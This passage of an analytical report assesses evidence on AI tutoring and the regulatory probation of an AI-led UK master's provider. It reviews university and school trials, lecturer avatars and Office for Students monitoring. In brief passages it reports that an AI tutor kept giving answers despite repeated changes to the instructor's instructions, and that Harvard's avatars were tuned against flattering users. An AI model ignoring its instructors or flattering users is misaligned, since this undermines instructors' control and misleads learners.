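The size of the loss supports the objection. If that 15 per cent accounted for the entire 0.29 loss, they would have lost an average of about 1.9 standard deviations each, or 19 marks on the example exam. A chatbot that people opened once or twice is unlikely to do that much damage. The instructors may instead have changed their teaching when the assistant arrived, or the two groups of 15 may have differed by chance. A few strict markers in one group could also have lowered its grades.

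"We don't have clear findings from the study," Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. The university is holding back a wider release. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms the people who use it, but better evidence that adding a chatbot to a course website doesn't improve results by itself.

The Maryland students also used the assistant differently from how LSI expects its students to use a tutor. Liu and colleagues found that about 74 per cent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11 per cent involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial therefore hardly tested AI feedback, which LSI provides weekly.

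### When AI replaces the class

In both university trials, AI supplemented a course that a person taught, whereas LSI plans to use it in place of lectures. The best-known test of AI as a replacement is *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which compared an AI tutor with a live class in a Harvard physics course. An earlier version, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, gives the number of students as 194. The researchers divided them into two groups, and each group had one lesson with the tutor and one in class.

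Students learned more in less time with the tutor than in the live class. This is impressive because the class used active learning, in which students work on problems together while the lecturer gives feedback. Active learning usually produces better results than a lecture, and Li and colleagues cite an average gain of 0.47 standard deviations in undergraduate science and mathematics.

The Harvard tutor also had more guidance than a general chatbot. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, Kestin gave it the activities that students did in class and the feedback notes he had prepared for them. He instructed it to make students think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. A good teacher had already done much of the work, and Kestin doesn't suggest that AI should replace professors.

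The trial is good evidence that an AI tutor can teach a well-prepared physics lesson, but two lessons are too few to show what would happen over a year. Novelty may help in the first week, and students who enjoy their first evening with the tutor may feel differently after forty. LSI needs its AI tutors to teach well through all ten chapters of each module, and it needs students to keep coming back.

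*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI and human tutors using material from the GRE, a test that many American graduate schools use for admissions. Its researchers randomly assigned students an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Both kinds of tutor knew which questions the student had got wrong in a first test, but neither could see the questions in the second. Students gained as much from AI tutors as from human tutors.

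The researchers also randomly assigned students to different AI models and added new models as they appeared. LSI could do the same when it replaces the model behind its tutor. For a few weeks, it would randomly give some students the new model and others the old one, then compare their results on the same test before switching everyone.

Admissions questions have right answers, so these results apply best to modules such as Applied Machine Learning, where a student either understands a concept like overfitting or doesn't. They provide little evidence on whether AI can teach someone to lead a project team or choose a good topic for a final project.

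### Help that does the work for the student

An AI tutor can raise marks during practice and lower them afterwards. Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes an experiment by researchers there with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that had teacher input and gave hints, and a third without AI.

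The ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48 per cent, and the version with hints by 127 per cent. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The students with hints largely avoided this loss, but their advantage in practice didn't lead to a similar advantage in the exam.

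A green rating for a topic on LSI's dashboards may only mean that the tutor gave the student plenty of help. LSI could check this by comparing ratings with marks in the invigilated exam. If many students with a green rating for a topic fail the exam questions on it, LSI should change the tutor's criteria for mastery.

Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish experiment, later took part in the 19-university trial. Most instructors in that trial required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before they received answers. The AI didn't always follow the instructors' instructions. One instructor told Li and colleagues that it kept answering the discussion questions even after several changes to its instructions. LSI's lessons present a challenge before the answer, but an approver should test whether a student can get the answer early by asking for it.

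Holding back answers can slow students down. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports a study of more than 6,000 American middle-school students, some of whom had AI help with mathematics practice while others used the same software without it. The students with AI progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. These results suggest that students with an AI tutor may practise less but more carefully, rather than practising more, as Khamooshi expects. The number of questions answered would therefore be a poor measure of success for LSI.

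### Getting students to use it

Even a tutor that coaches well can't help students who ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Students used the site during daily remedial mathematics sessions, and the tutor was set to coach them rather than give answers. Their results improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or 0.14 for a student who took part actively all year.

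These gains are modest, less than one and a half marks on the example exam even for the most active students, and similar to the gains from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Students seldom used Khanmigo, so the trial mostly measured the benefit of ordinary practice.

Younger children used AI even less in the two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026). Nearly half of those left to use a literacy platform alone never opened it, although their schools had set aside time for it. The others averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a person to encourage them raised the average by one to four minutes.

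Teachers in Sierra Leone had much more success. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, and about 69 per cent of their students reached the target of 12 hours. Results rose by 0.258 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60 per cent of it. Google was testing its own product, but it paid an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests.

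In each lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, set pairs of students to work on it with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up at the end. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2 per cent. The trial therefore tested the combination of teacher, classmate and AI, and can't show what effect Gemini would have had alone.

Teachers also choose the work in Goblins, a mathematics practice site described in *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Half of 6,000 students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week on it, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in a year-end test than similar students who used it less. But this wasn't a randomised trial, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Only 6 per cent of students used it for half an hour a week.

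### Why the results differ

The table compares the trials by what the AI did, who directed its use and what the other students received.

| Trial | What the AI did | Who directed its use | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Coaching, practice and role-play, usually with an attempt before the answer | The instructor who designed it | Similar classes waiting for their AI tools | Gain of 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations |
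| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Mostly direct answers | Students, if they wanted it | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Loss of 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Kestin and colleagues, Harvard | Guided a prepared lesson | The lecturer who planned the lesson | Live active-learning class | More learning in less time |
| Knowledge at Wharton, Turkey | Answers for one group, hints for another | Students, in set practice sessions | Practice without AI | Grades 17 per cent lower with answers; little loss with hints |
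| Google, Sierra Leone | Mostly guiding questions | The class teacher | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Gain of 0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Coaching, but seldom used | Students, in set remedial sessions | Students without the programme | Gain of 0.06 to 0.08 a year |

The good results come from trials in which a teacher designed or led the work, the AI made students think first, and students used the AI. These features usually appear together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The trial by Li and colleagues included 33 types of AI tool but too few classes to tell which worked best. Results from Tennessee suggest that coaching isn't enough if students don't use it, and those from Turkey suggest that heavy use can be harmful if the AI gives away the answers.

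The measured benefit of an AI tutor also depends on what it is compared with. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI tutor may add more there than in a school with plenty of them. The Harvard tutor was compared with an excellent class. At Maryland, students without the assistant could use ChatGPT or another AI tool, so the trial compared the university's chatbot with whatever students were already using.

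The fairest comparison for LSI would be an online master's with recorded lectures, weekly live seminars and students who use ordinary chatbots at home. None of these trials compared AI tutoring with such a course. An applicant choosing between the two has good reason to think that AI tutoring can work, but no direct evidence about which would teach more.

### What personalisation adds

LSI's tutor is available late at night, and it also adapts to each student. An online Python programming course tested one form of adaptation on its own. According to The Hechinger Report, some students received practice problems in an order chosen for them, while others worked through a fixed order. The software was meant to give the first group problems that were hard enough to interest them without overwhelming them.

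The personalised group did better in the final exam after five months. The researchers equated the difference to six to nine months of extra schooling, but Angel Chung, who invented the tutor, said this was "not a perfect estimate". The result is still encouraging for LSI because the course was online, lasted longer than one of its semesters and taught a technical skill.

Evidence for adjusting the difficulty of problems supports only one of the ways LSI personalises teaching. LSI also uses examples from students' jobs, such as explaining overfitting to a hospital worker with an example from the hospital. The familiar example may help the student remember the idea, or it may tie the idea too closely to one workplace. LSI could test this by giving half its students examples from their own jobs and half examples from another industry, then setting both groups an exam question about a third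 industry.

### Checking what the AI writes

AI will also draft much of the material that LSI's students read, which has been researched less than AI tutoring. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkish private schools, where some of the teachers received an AI assistant. Their students became less motivated, and exam scores fell among those with weaker teachers.

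Sungu, who also worked on this experiment, thinks some teachers used the assistant to produce homework and lesson plans with "very minimal interaction", instead of using it to improve their own work. A weaker teacher may hand out a dull exercise that a strong one might notice and rewrite. LSI's chain of reviewers should reduce this risk if they have time to rewrite the AI's drafts.

Google and the education company Eedi went further in a trial that *Research Notes* summarises on a Stanford University website. During live mathematics tutoring, a human tutor checked each reply from an AI system called LearnLM before students saw it. Students' results improved, but this required a person in every conversation. LSI's tutor answers at any hour, so the school relies on later audits instead. It could use human review briefly at the start of each new module, when mistakes are most likely, and then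 publish how often the reviewers corrected the AI.

### A lecturer's face on the screen

LSI's students can have an avatar present the material. The tutoring trials mostly tested explanations, questions and practice, so their results apply more to LSI's tutor than to the avatar. They can't show whether an avatar works as well as a lecturer on video.

The closest evidence from these studies is about students' use of the tools rather than their learning. Goblins students could talk aloud with a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Jing Liu, who studied both Goblins and the Maryland assistant, suspects that this helped attract students who are often hard to engage. "It was like talking to your own teacher," Liu told Barshay. But the students already knew the real teacher, who also chose the problems, so an avatar of a stranger may be less appealing.

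Several universities already use avatars of their staff. *哈佛“克隆”了7位名师* ("Harvard 'clones' seven star teachers"; Li Sihui and Wang Wucheng, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ScienceNet, describes three avatars at Imperial College London's business school that answer questions in its online and executive MBA courses. At the University of Illinois, about a dozen business teachers have a digital voice or video double. After one 30-minute recording, a teacher can update a lecture by editing the script, without returning to the studio.

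A university can update an avatar video by changing the script, which is useful in a subject that changes every few months. If it had to film a lecturer again, it might leave an outdated video in place for another year. But students benefit from the update only if somebody checks the new script. LSI could test the avatar by recording a lecturer reading one chapter, giving half the students that video and the other half an avatar video with the same words, and setting a short test a week later.

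### Harvard's $699 avatars

Harvard Business School's Foundry programme, which opened in April 2026, includes an eight-week online course for people starting companies. One selling point is that they can rehearse investor pitches, sales calls and board meetings with avatars of seven Harvard professors and senior lecturers. *Harvard’s $699 startup bootcamp has professors who never sleep* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 760 founders had taken part by August.

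The $699 price is less than 1 per cent of a year's tuition on Harvard's MBA, but the course gives no academic credit. Participants also get live sessions with human experts and a chance to pitch for $100,000. Shikhar Ghosh, one of the professors with an avatar, said the aim was to help founders prepare rather than to create a substitute, so that they could spend their time with him on questions that need human judgement. Khamooshi makes much the same case for LSI, but Harvard's avatars come with scheduled live sessions, which LSI's first online students may not have.

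Harvard's staff took part voluntarily, sat for interviews and recordings, and gave feedback on their avatars. David Joyner, who made an avatar of himself for a Georgia Tech course, told Osmonbekov that this collaboration is essential because without it nobody can know whether an avatar represents the teacher. If LSI's avatars depict named academics, students should be told whether those academics have checked what the avatars say. If the avatars are invented, LSI should name the academic responsible for the script.

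The Foundry team also tried to stop the avatars from flattering people. Tom Eisenmann, who helps lead the programme, says that almost no business idea wins approval at the first attempt and that one user spent ten hours revising a plan with the AI, Li Sihui and Wang Wucheng report. A journalist tested the avatar of lecturer Jeff Bussgang by pitching a faster delivery service for bananas, and neither the avatar nor the real Bussgang endorsed the idea. This was an easy test because the idea was absurd. A mediocre plan that sounds sensible would be a harder one, and LSI's tutor will see many more mediocre essays than absurd ones.

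Bussgang finds the avatar a little creepy but says students love it. Harvard has not reported results, such as whether the rehearsals help founders raise money, and nobody has compared Foundry's users with similar founders who practised on friends.

Participants in Harvard's Foundry know before they pay that they will be talking to avatars. Students who didn't expect AI to play a large part in their course may react differently. In 2025, students on a coding course at the University of Staffordshire objected to how it used AI in teaching. LSI is closer to Foundry than to Staffordshire, because its advertising puts the AI tutor first. If its students complain, it is more likely to be about getting less human contact than they expected.

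### Which findings apply to working adults?

The 19-university trial is the best guide to how much students might learn on LSI's degrees. It ran for full terms, included graduate classes in similar subjects and measured learning with exams taken without AI. But instructors still taught those classes, and there is no separate result for online graduate students. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for adding a well-designed AI tutor to a master's degree than for removing the lectures.

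The danger of getting answers too easily probably applies to adults as well as to teenagers in Turkey. A student who sits down after work with a quiz due at midnight has a strong reason to ask for the solution. Instructors in the 19-university trial saw students use AI more as deadlines approached. LSI could sort a sample of its tutor's conversations into requests for answers, practice and feedback, as Liu and colleagues did, and check whether the proportions change in the few hours before a deadline.

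The low use of AI in American schools is less relevant to LSI, whose students choose the course, pay thousands of pounds for it and can't reach most of the teaching without opening the platform. They are more likely to struggle to find ten or twenty hours a week around a job for a year or two. Students in Sierra Leone had a teacher and a timetable to keep them going, but an online student at LSI may have neither on most evenings. None of these trials shows how many working adults would keep studying with an AI tutor for that long.

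Students may also contact academics less when they have AI. Some instructors told Li and colleagues that fewer students emailed or visited them. At Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to say they asked instructors fewer questions. LSI leaves students to request most individual meetings, so its academics could have plenty of free time but see few students. Fixed appointments would work better than waiting for students to ask.

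People with a weaker background may gain less. In Sierra Leone, Google found that students who started out stronger in mathematics benefited more. By Google's figures, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one the same distance below average gained only 0.06. LSI should report exam results separately for students without a technical degree, because a good average could hide a group that the tutor isn't helping.

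The trials provide the least evidence about the final project, which is a third of the degree. Students have to choose a problem, work on it for months and defend their decisions, and no test in physics or school mathematics measures how well they do this. Human supervision is the safer choice for this part until someone tests an alternative.

LSI could eventually run its own trial, for example by giving half the students on a module a weekly seminar with an academic and half only the AI tutor, then comparing their exam marks. A simple trial would need about 175 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The total of 350 is the number of students LSI hopes to have in its third year of teaching, and more than ten times the 30 it once planned for its first intake.

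## What will be checked during probation

LSI can keep its degree awarding powers without running such a trial, but it has to show the Office for Students (OfS) that its plans work with real students. The OfS monitors how a school on probation carries out its New DAPs plan and then decides whether to grant it full powers.

### Reports, visits and a final assessment

The current rules are in the Office for Students' *Degree awarding powers in England* (2025), a guide for providers. The plan covers the first three years of probation, and assessors use the fourth to judge whether the school meets the criteria in full.

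| Step | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Short self-assessment | Every quarter | OfS staff compare the school's progress with its plan |
| Detailed self-assessment | At set points in Years One and Two | Assessors examine the school's evidence against the criteria |
| Visit | About once a year | Assessors spend one or two days meeting staff and students |
| Observation | During visits or at other times | Assessors watch events such as an examination board |
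| Final assessment | Before the powers expire | Assessors judge every criterion on the evidence of the whole probation |

At least two academic experts and an OfS officer do this work, and the OfS tries to use the same officer and one of the same experts as in the original assessment. The school appoints someone to liaise with the assessors, but that person can't sit in on their meetings with students, so students can criticise the AI tutor without anyone from LSI in the room.

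After each monitoring assessment, the assessors decide whether the school is keeping its academic standards secure and whether its progress is sufficient, sufficient with corrections, or insufficient. A school that needs corrections has to write an action plan, and the OfS may visit it more often.

LSI's Year One began on 13 March 2026, whether or not it had students. If the OfS counts quarters from that date, LSI should have sent two self-assessments by the end of September. If the first students start in February 2027, Year One will include only about a month of teaching. Assessors could check recruitment and committees in that time, but they would have no exam scripts to read until the summer. The first full-time students would finish around the end of Year Two.

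A school must promptly tell the Office for Students (OfS) about anything that may prevent it from carrying out its plan. An eight-month delay to a launch would surely count, so LSI should have given the OfS revised dates and added the milestones its assessors asked for. The OfS records that another new provider, the Academy of Live Technology, made all such changes before it received its powers, but the entry for LSI has no similar statement.

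The OfS normally publishes an assessment report once it has decided on an application, but its guidance doesn't commit it to publishing quarterly self-assessments or the findings of monitoring visits. A student applying in 2027 may have to ask LSI for the latest judgement.

### How probation can end

If LSI passes, the OfS can replace its probationary powers with full powers, normally for another four years. LSI could later apply for powers with no end date. If LSI falls short, the OfS's Quality Assessment Committee can advise that LSI is likely to meet the criteria within 12 months. The OfS must give a school at least 28 days to respond before finally refusing full powers.

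The OfS can also extend probation for reasons unrelated to a school's performance. According to *Orders made by the OfS*, the training company Multiverse received two extra years because the regulator's pause on applications had delayed its assessment. An extension in 2030 would therefore not by itself show whether LSI had passed or failed. LSI's power to award degrees ends on 12 March 2030 unless the OfS extends or replaces the present order.

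### What the assessors wanted watched

LSI's assessors left six practical matters for probation to settle. The table suggests what would count as good and bad evidence on each.

| Matter | Evidence of success | Evidence of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Programme and module leaders start on the planned dates and know their subjects | A few people still hold most of the posts |
| Assignment briefs | External examiners agree that tasks and marking criteria fit the learning outcomes | Students can pass a model-building task mainly by writing well |
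| AGS | Course records, marks and transcripts agree when an assessor traces a sample | Staff keep separate spreadsheets, or students receive different versions of a brief |
| Online students | They attend live sessions, use their tutors and do as well as hybrid students | They leave more often or seldom speak to an academic |
| Appeals | People with no earlier role decide cases on time and record their reasons | LSI misses deadlines or deletes evidence during a case |
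| AI in teaching and assessment | LSI publishes error rates and retests the tutor before changing its model | Students find the errors first, or LSI can't say which model they used |

Recruitment is the easiest thing to check, and the Office for Students assessors wanted it monitored in Year One. They could test the AGS almost as easily by choosing five students and following each mark from the marker to the transcript.

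Appeals are harder to interpret. With 30 students, LSI might receive none in its first year, which could mean that marking was fair or that students didn't know how to appeal. LSI could run a mock appeal to test the procedure.

Until LSI has hybrid students to compare with its online ones, assessors can look at attendance, tutor meetings and reasons for leaving. LSI wants 60 per cent of its students to give feedback each year, or 18 in an intake of 30. The other 12 could include students who have stopped logging in, so LSI should contact them individually instead of relying on the survey.

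Students are also supposed to influence decisions through a Student Experience Committee. LSI planned to set it up in the last quarter of Year One and have it meet three times a year. LSI doesn't intend to have a formal students' union while it has fewer than 500 students, so this committee matters more than it would at a large university. Its minutes should show at least one complaint that led to a change.

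The management of AI needs the most careful evidence, because a small audit can miss many errors. If academics checked 200 of the tutor's replies at random and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a student who received 2,000 replies during the degree might see 30 wrong ones. LSI would need a larger sample, especially in technical modules, and a way to correct wrong replies that students had already received.

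### The minimum rates for a master's degree

The OfS also sets minimum rates for student continuation, completion and progression, under a condition of registration called B3. Continuation is the share of students who are still studying or have qualified about a year after starting full-time, or two years after starting part-time. Completion is the share who eventually qualify. Progression is the share who go on to professional or managerial work, further study or another positive outcome, measured by a survey about 15 months after they finish.

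The Office for Students' *Numerical thresholds for condition B3* (2023) gives these minimums for taught master's courses:

| Mode | Continuation | Completion | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Part-time | 65% | 65% | 85% |

A school that falls below a minimum does not automatically breach the condition, because the OfS first considers the school's circumstances. If the OfS finds a breach, it can fine the school, suspend parts of its registration or remove it from the register.

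The progression rate would be a poor measure of LSI's teaching, because LSI aims its courses at people in mid-career, and a manager who takes the degree and stays in the same job can still count as a success. The continuation rate is a better early warning, since students who get too little help may leave.

In *Future approach to quality regulation* (June 2026), the Office for Students decided to drop the minimum for progression and keep the other two. It will also check the minimums through its rating scheme, the Teaching Excellence Framework. The first round of new ratings starts in 2027-28 and covers undergraduate courses. Taught postgraduate courses join in the second round, which is planned to start in 2030-31, after LSI's present powers expire.

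LSI could be rated earlier if it opens its planned undergraduate courses, but the OfS won't rate student outcomes where it has too little data. The OfS also planned to consult on whether a Bronze rating, the second lowest, should affect a school's eligibility to apply for or extend degree awarding powers.

### What can 30 students prove?

Suppose LSI's first intake is 30 full-time students, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing. On average 24 would continue, which is exactly the minimum. But in about one intake out of four, 22 or fewer would continue by chance alone, and LSI would report a rate of 73 per cent or less.

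The Office for Students (OfS) allows for this uncertainty. Under its *Regulatory advice 20*, it generally opens an assessment when it is about 90 per cent confident that a school's underlying rate is below the minimum, and it looks for about 95 per cent confidence before taking more intrusive action. On a simple calculation, LSI would reach the first threshold if only 20 of the 30 students continued, and the second if only 19 did. The OfS's own statistical method could move either number by about one student.

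A third of the class could therefore leave before the figures alone gave the OfS a strong reason to act. With 300 students and the same rate of 73 per cent, the OfS could be over 99 per cent confident that the underlying rate was too low.

A good first result is also weak evidence. If LSI's underlying retention rate were only 70 per cent, it would still have about a one in six chance of keeping at least 24 of its first 30 students. Splitting the intake makes the evidence weaker still, because with 15 full-time and 15 part-time students, one person leaving changes a group's rate by almost seven percentage points.

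One graduate's job could decide whether LSI meets the full-time minimum for progression. If 24 students graduate and half of them answer the survey, nine positive outcomes out of 12 would put LSI above the minimum, at 75 per cent, and eight would put it below, at 67 per cent.

Some figures will also arrive too late to use during probation. The OfS measures completion about four years after a full-time start, so it would not do this until 2031 for students who begin in February 2027. Assessors will have to rely more on marked work, interviews and LSI's own records. These are better evidence than percentages for a small first intake, because someone can ask each student who left why they did.

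### A school that finished its probation

The London Interdisciplinary School, in east London, illustrates the whole process. Like LSI, it received its powers before it had any students. Its first undergraduates arrived in September 2021, just as its probation took effect, and a master's course followed a year later. In 2022-23 it had 100 students, ten of them postgraduates.

The Office for Students' *Degree awarding powers assessment report for The London Interdisciplinary School Limited* (2025) describes the monitoring. The school submitted seven self-assessments. The Quality Assurance Agency, which did this work for the OfS at the time, made three campus visits and 15 observations. Its staff watched teaching, an examination board, student induction and training for markers, and met students from the first intake.

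The school asked for full powers in December 2023. The assessors carried out the final assessment on paper from March to September 2024, since they already had the records of the earlier visits. They also asked to see the school's online learning platform. The school passed, and the OfS gave it full powers from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2028.

This case should encourage LSI because it shows that a small school with an unusual curriculum can pass. The OfS shortened the probation for the master's course to two years and three months so that it would end at the same time as the undergraduate one. LSI could still build a record longer than that if it starts teaching in February 2027.

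The London Interdisciplinary School had students from the first day of its probation, whereas LSI may have none for the first eleven months of its own. The Interdisciplinary School also had 24 academic staff, so assessors could watch people teach. At LSI, much of the teaching will happen in private conversations between a student and the AI tutor, so assessors will have to read those conversations to observe it, ideally choosing the sample themselves.

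### If the teaching disappoints or the school closes

Monitoring protects future students better than current ones, because a critical report in 2028 can't restore a year that someone has already spent studying. Current students have other protections, which work best while the school is still open.

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, LSI has to provide its courses with reasonable care and skill. What it tells applicants about a course can become part of the contract if they rely on it. If LSI promises a weekly live seminar and doesn't hold it, a student can ask for the missing teaching or some money back. A student who simply dislikes learning from software has a weak case, because LSI advertises its AI tutor prominently. Applicants should save the course page and any emails on the day they accept. Those who accept online normally have 14 days to cancel.

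Students who can't settle a dispute with LSI can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews complaints about universities and colleges in England and Wales for free. They normally have to finish the school's own complaints procedure first, then apply within 12 months. The adjudicator can decide that LSI ignored its own marking rules or failed to provide promised teaching, and recommend a new hearing or compensation, but it can't decide what mark an essay deserved. Students can also report concerns to the OfS, though it doesn't resolve individual disputes.

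The OfS requires registered providers to have a student protection plan, which sets out how students could finish if a course or the whole school closed. Common measures include teaching existing students to the end, helping them transfer and refunding fees. LSI has no validating university that could step in, so it should name in its plan another university that would consider its students, though that university would still decide how many of their credits to accept. LSI should also state who would keep the AI tutor and the AGS running while students finished, since Geeks licenses some of the systems to LSI.

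A refund policy is worth little if the school has no money. Paying monthly limits how much a student can lose. Paying at least part of the fee by credit card may also let the student claim against the card company.

Probation applies to the school's degree-awarding powers, and the degrees it awards in that time are full degrees. They remain valid if the powers later expire or the OfS revokes them. Spurgeon's College lost its powers in April 2026 after its higher education courses closed, which stopped it from awarding more degrees but did not cancel those it had already awarded. Employers may still think less of a degree from a closed school, and checking it may take longer, so graduates should keep their certificate, transcript and course specification.

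Students who are halfway through would lose the most if LSI's degree-awarding powers ended. They might have enough credits for a postgraduate certificate or diploma, but LSI could no longer award either. Anyone who expects to finish close to March 2030 has reason to ask what LSI has arranged for that case.

### Questions to ask before accepting an offer

Applicants should ask for written answers, because a promise on the phone is hard to prove. A document or figure would settle each of these questions.

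| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| How many master's students do you have, and when did they start? | Enrolment figures for each course and intake |
| How much live teaching will I get? | A timetable for my mode of study, with guaranteed hours |
| Who will lead my modules? | Names, qualifications and start dates |
| How well is your probation going? | The updated New DAPs plan and the latest monitoring judgement |
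| How often does the AI tutor make mistakes in my subject? | The latest audit, with the number of replies checked |
| Can students pass without doing well in the exam? | The pass rules and average exam and coursework marks for each module |
| What do outside academics think of the marking? | The external examiners' latest reports and LSI's replies |
| How many students leave? | The number who started, left and finished in each intake |
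| What will I pay in total? | An offer letter with the full fee, any increases and the refund terms |
| What happens if you close or lose your powers before I finish? | The student protection plan and my latest possible finishing date |

LSI should be able to answer the questions about teaching, staff, fees and closure now. It can't give useful figures for marks or dropouts until its first students have finished a semester. Applicants who aren't in a hurry could wait until then and ask again.
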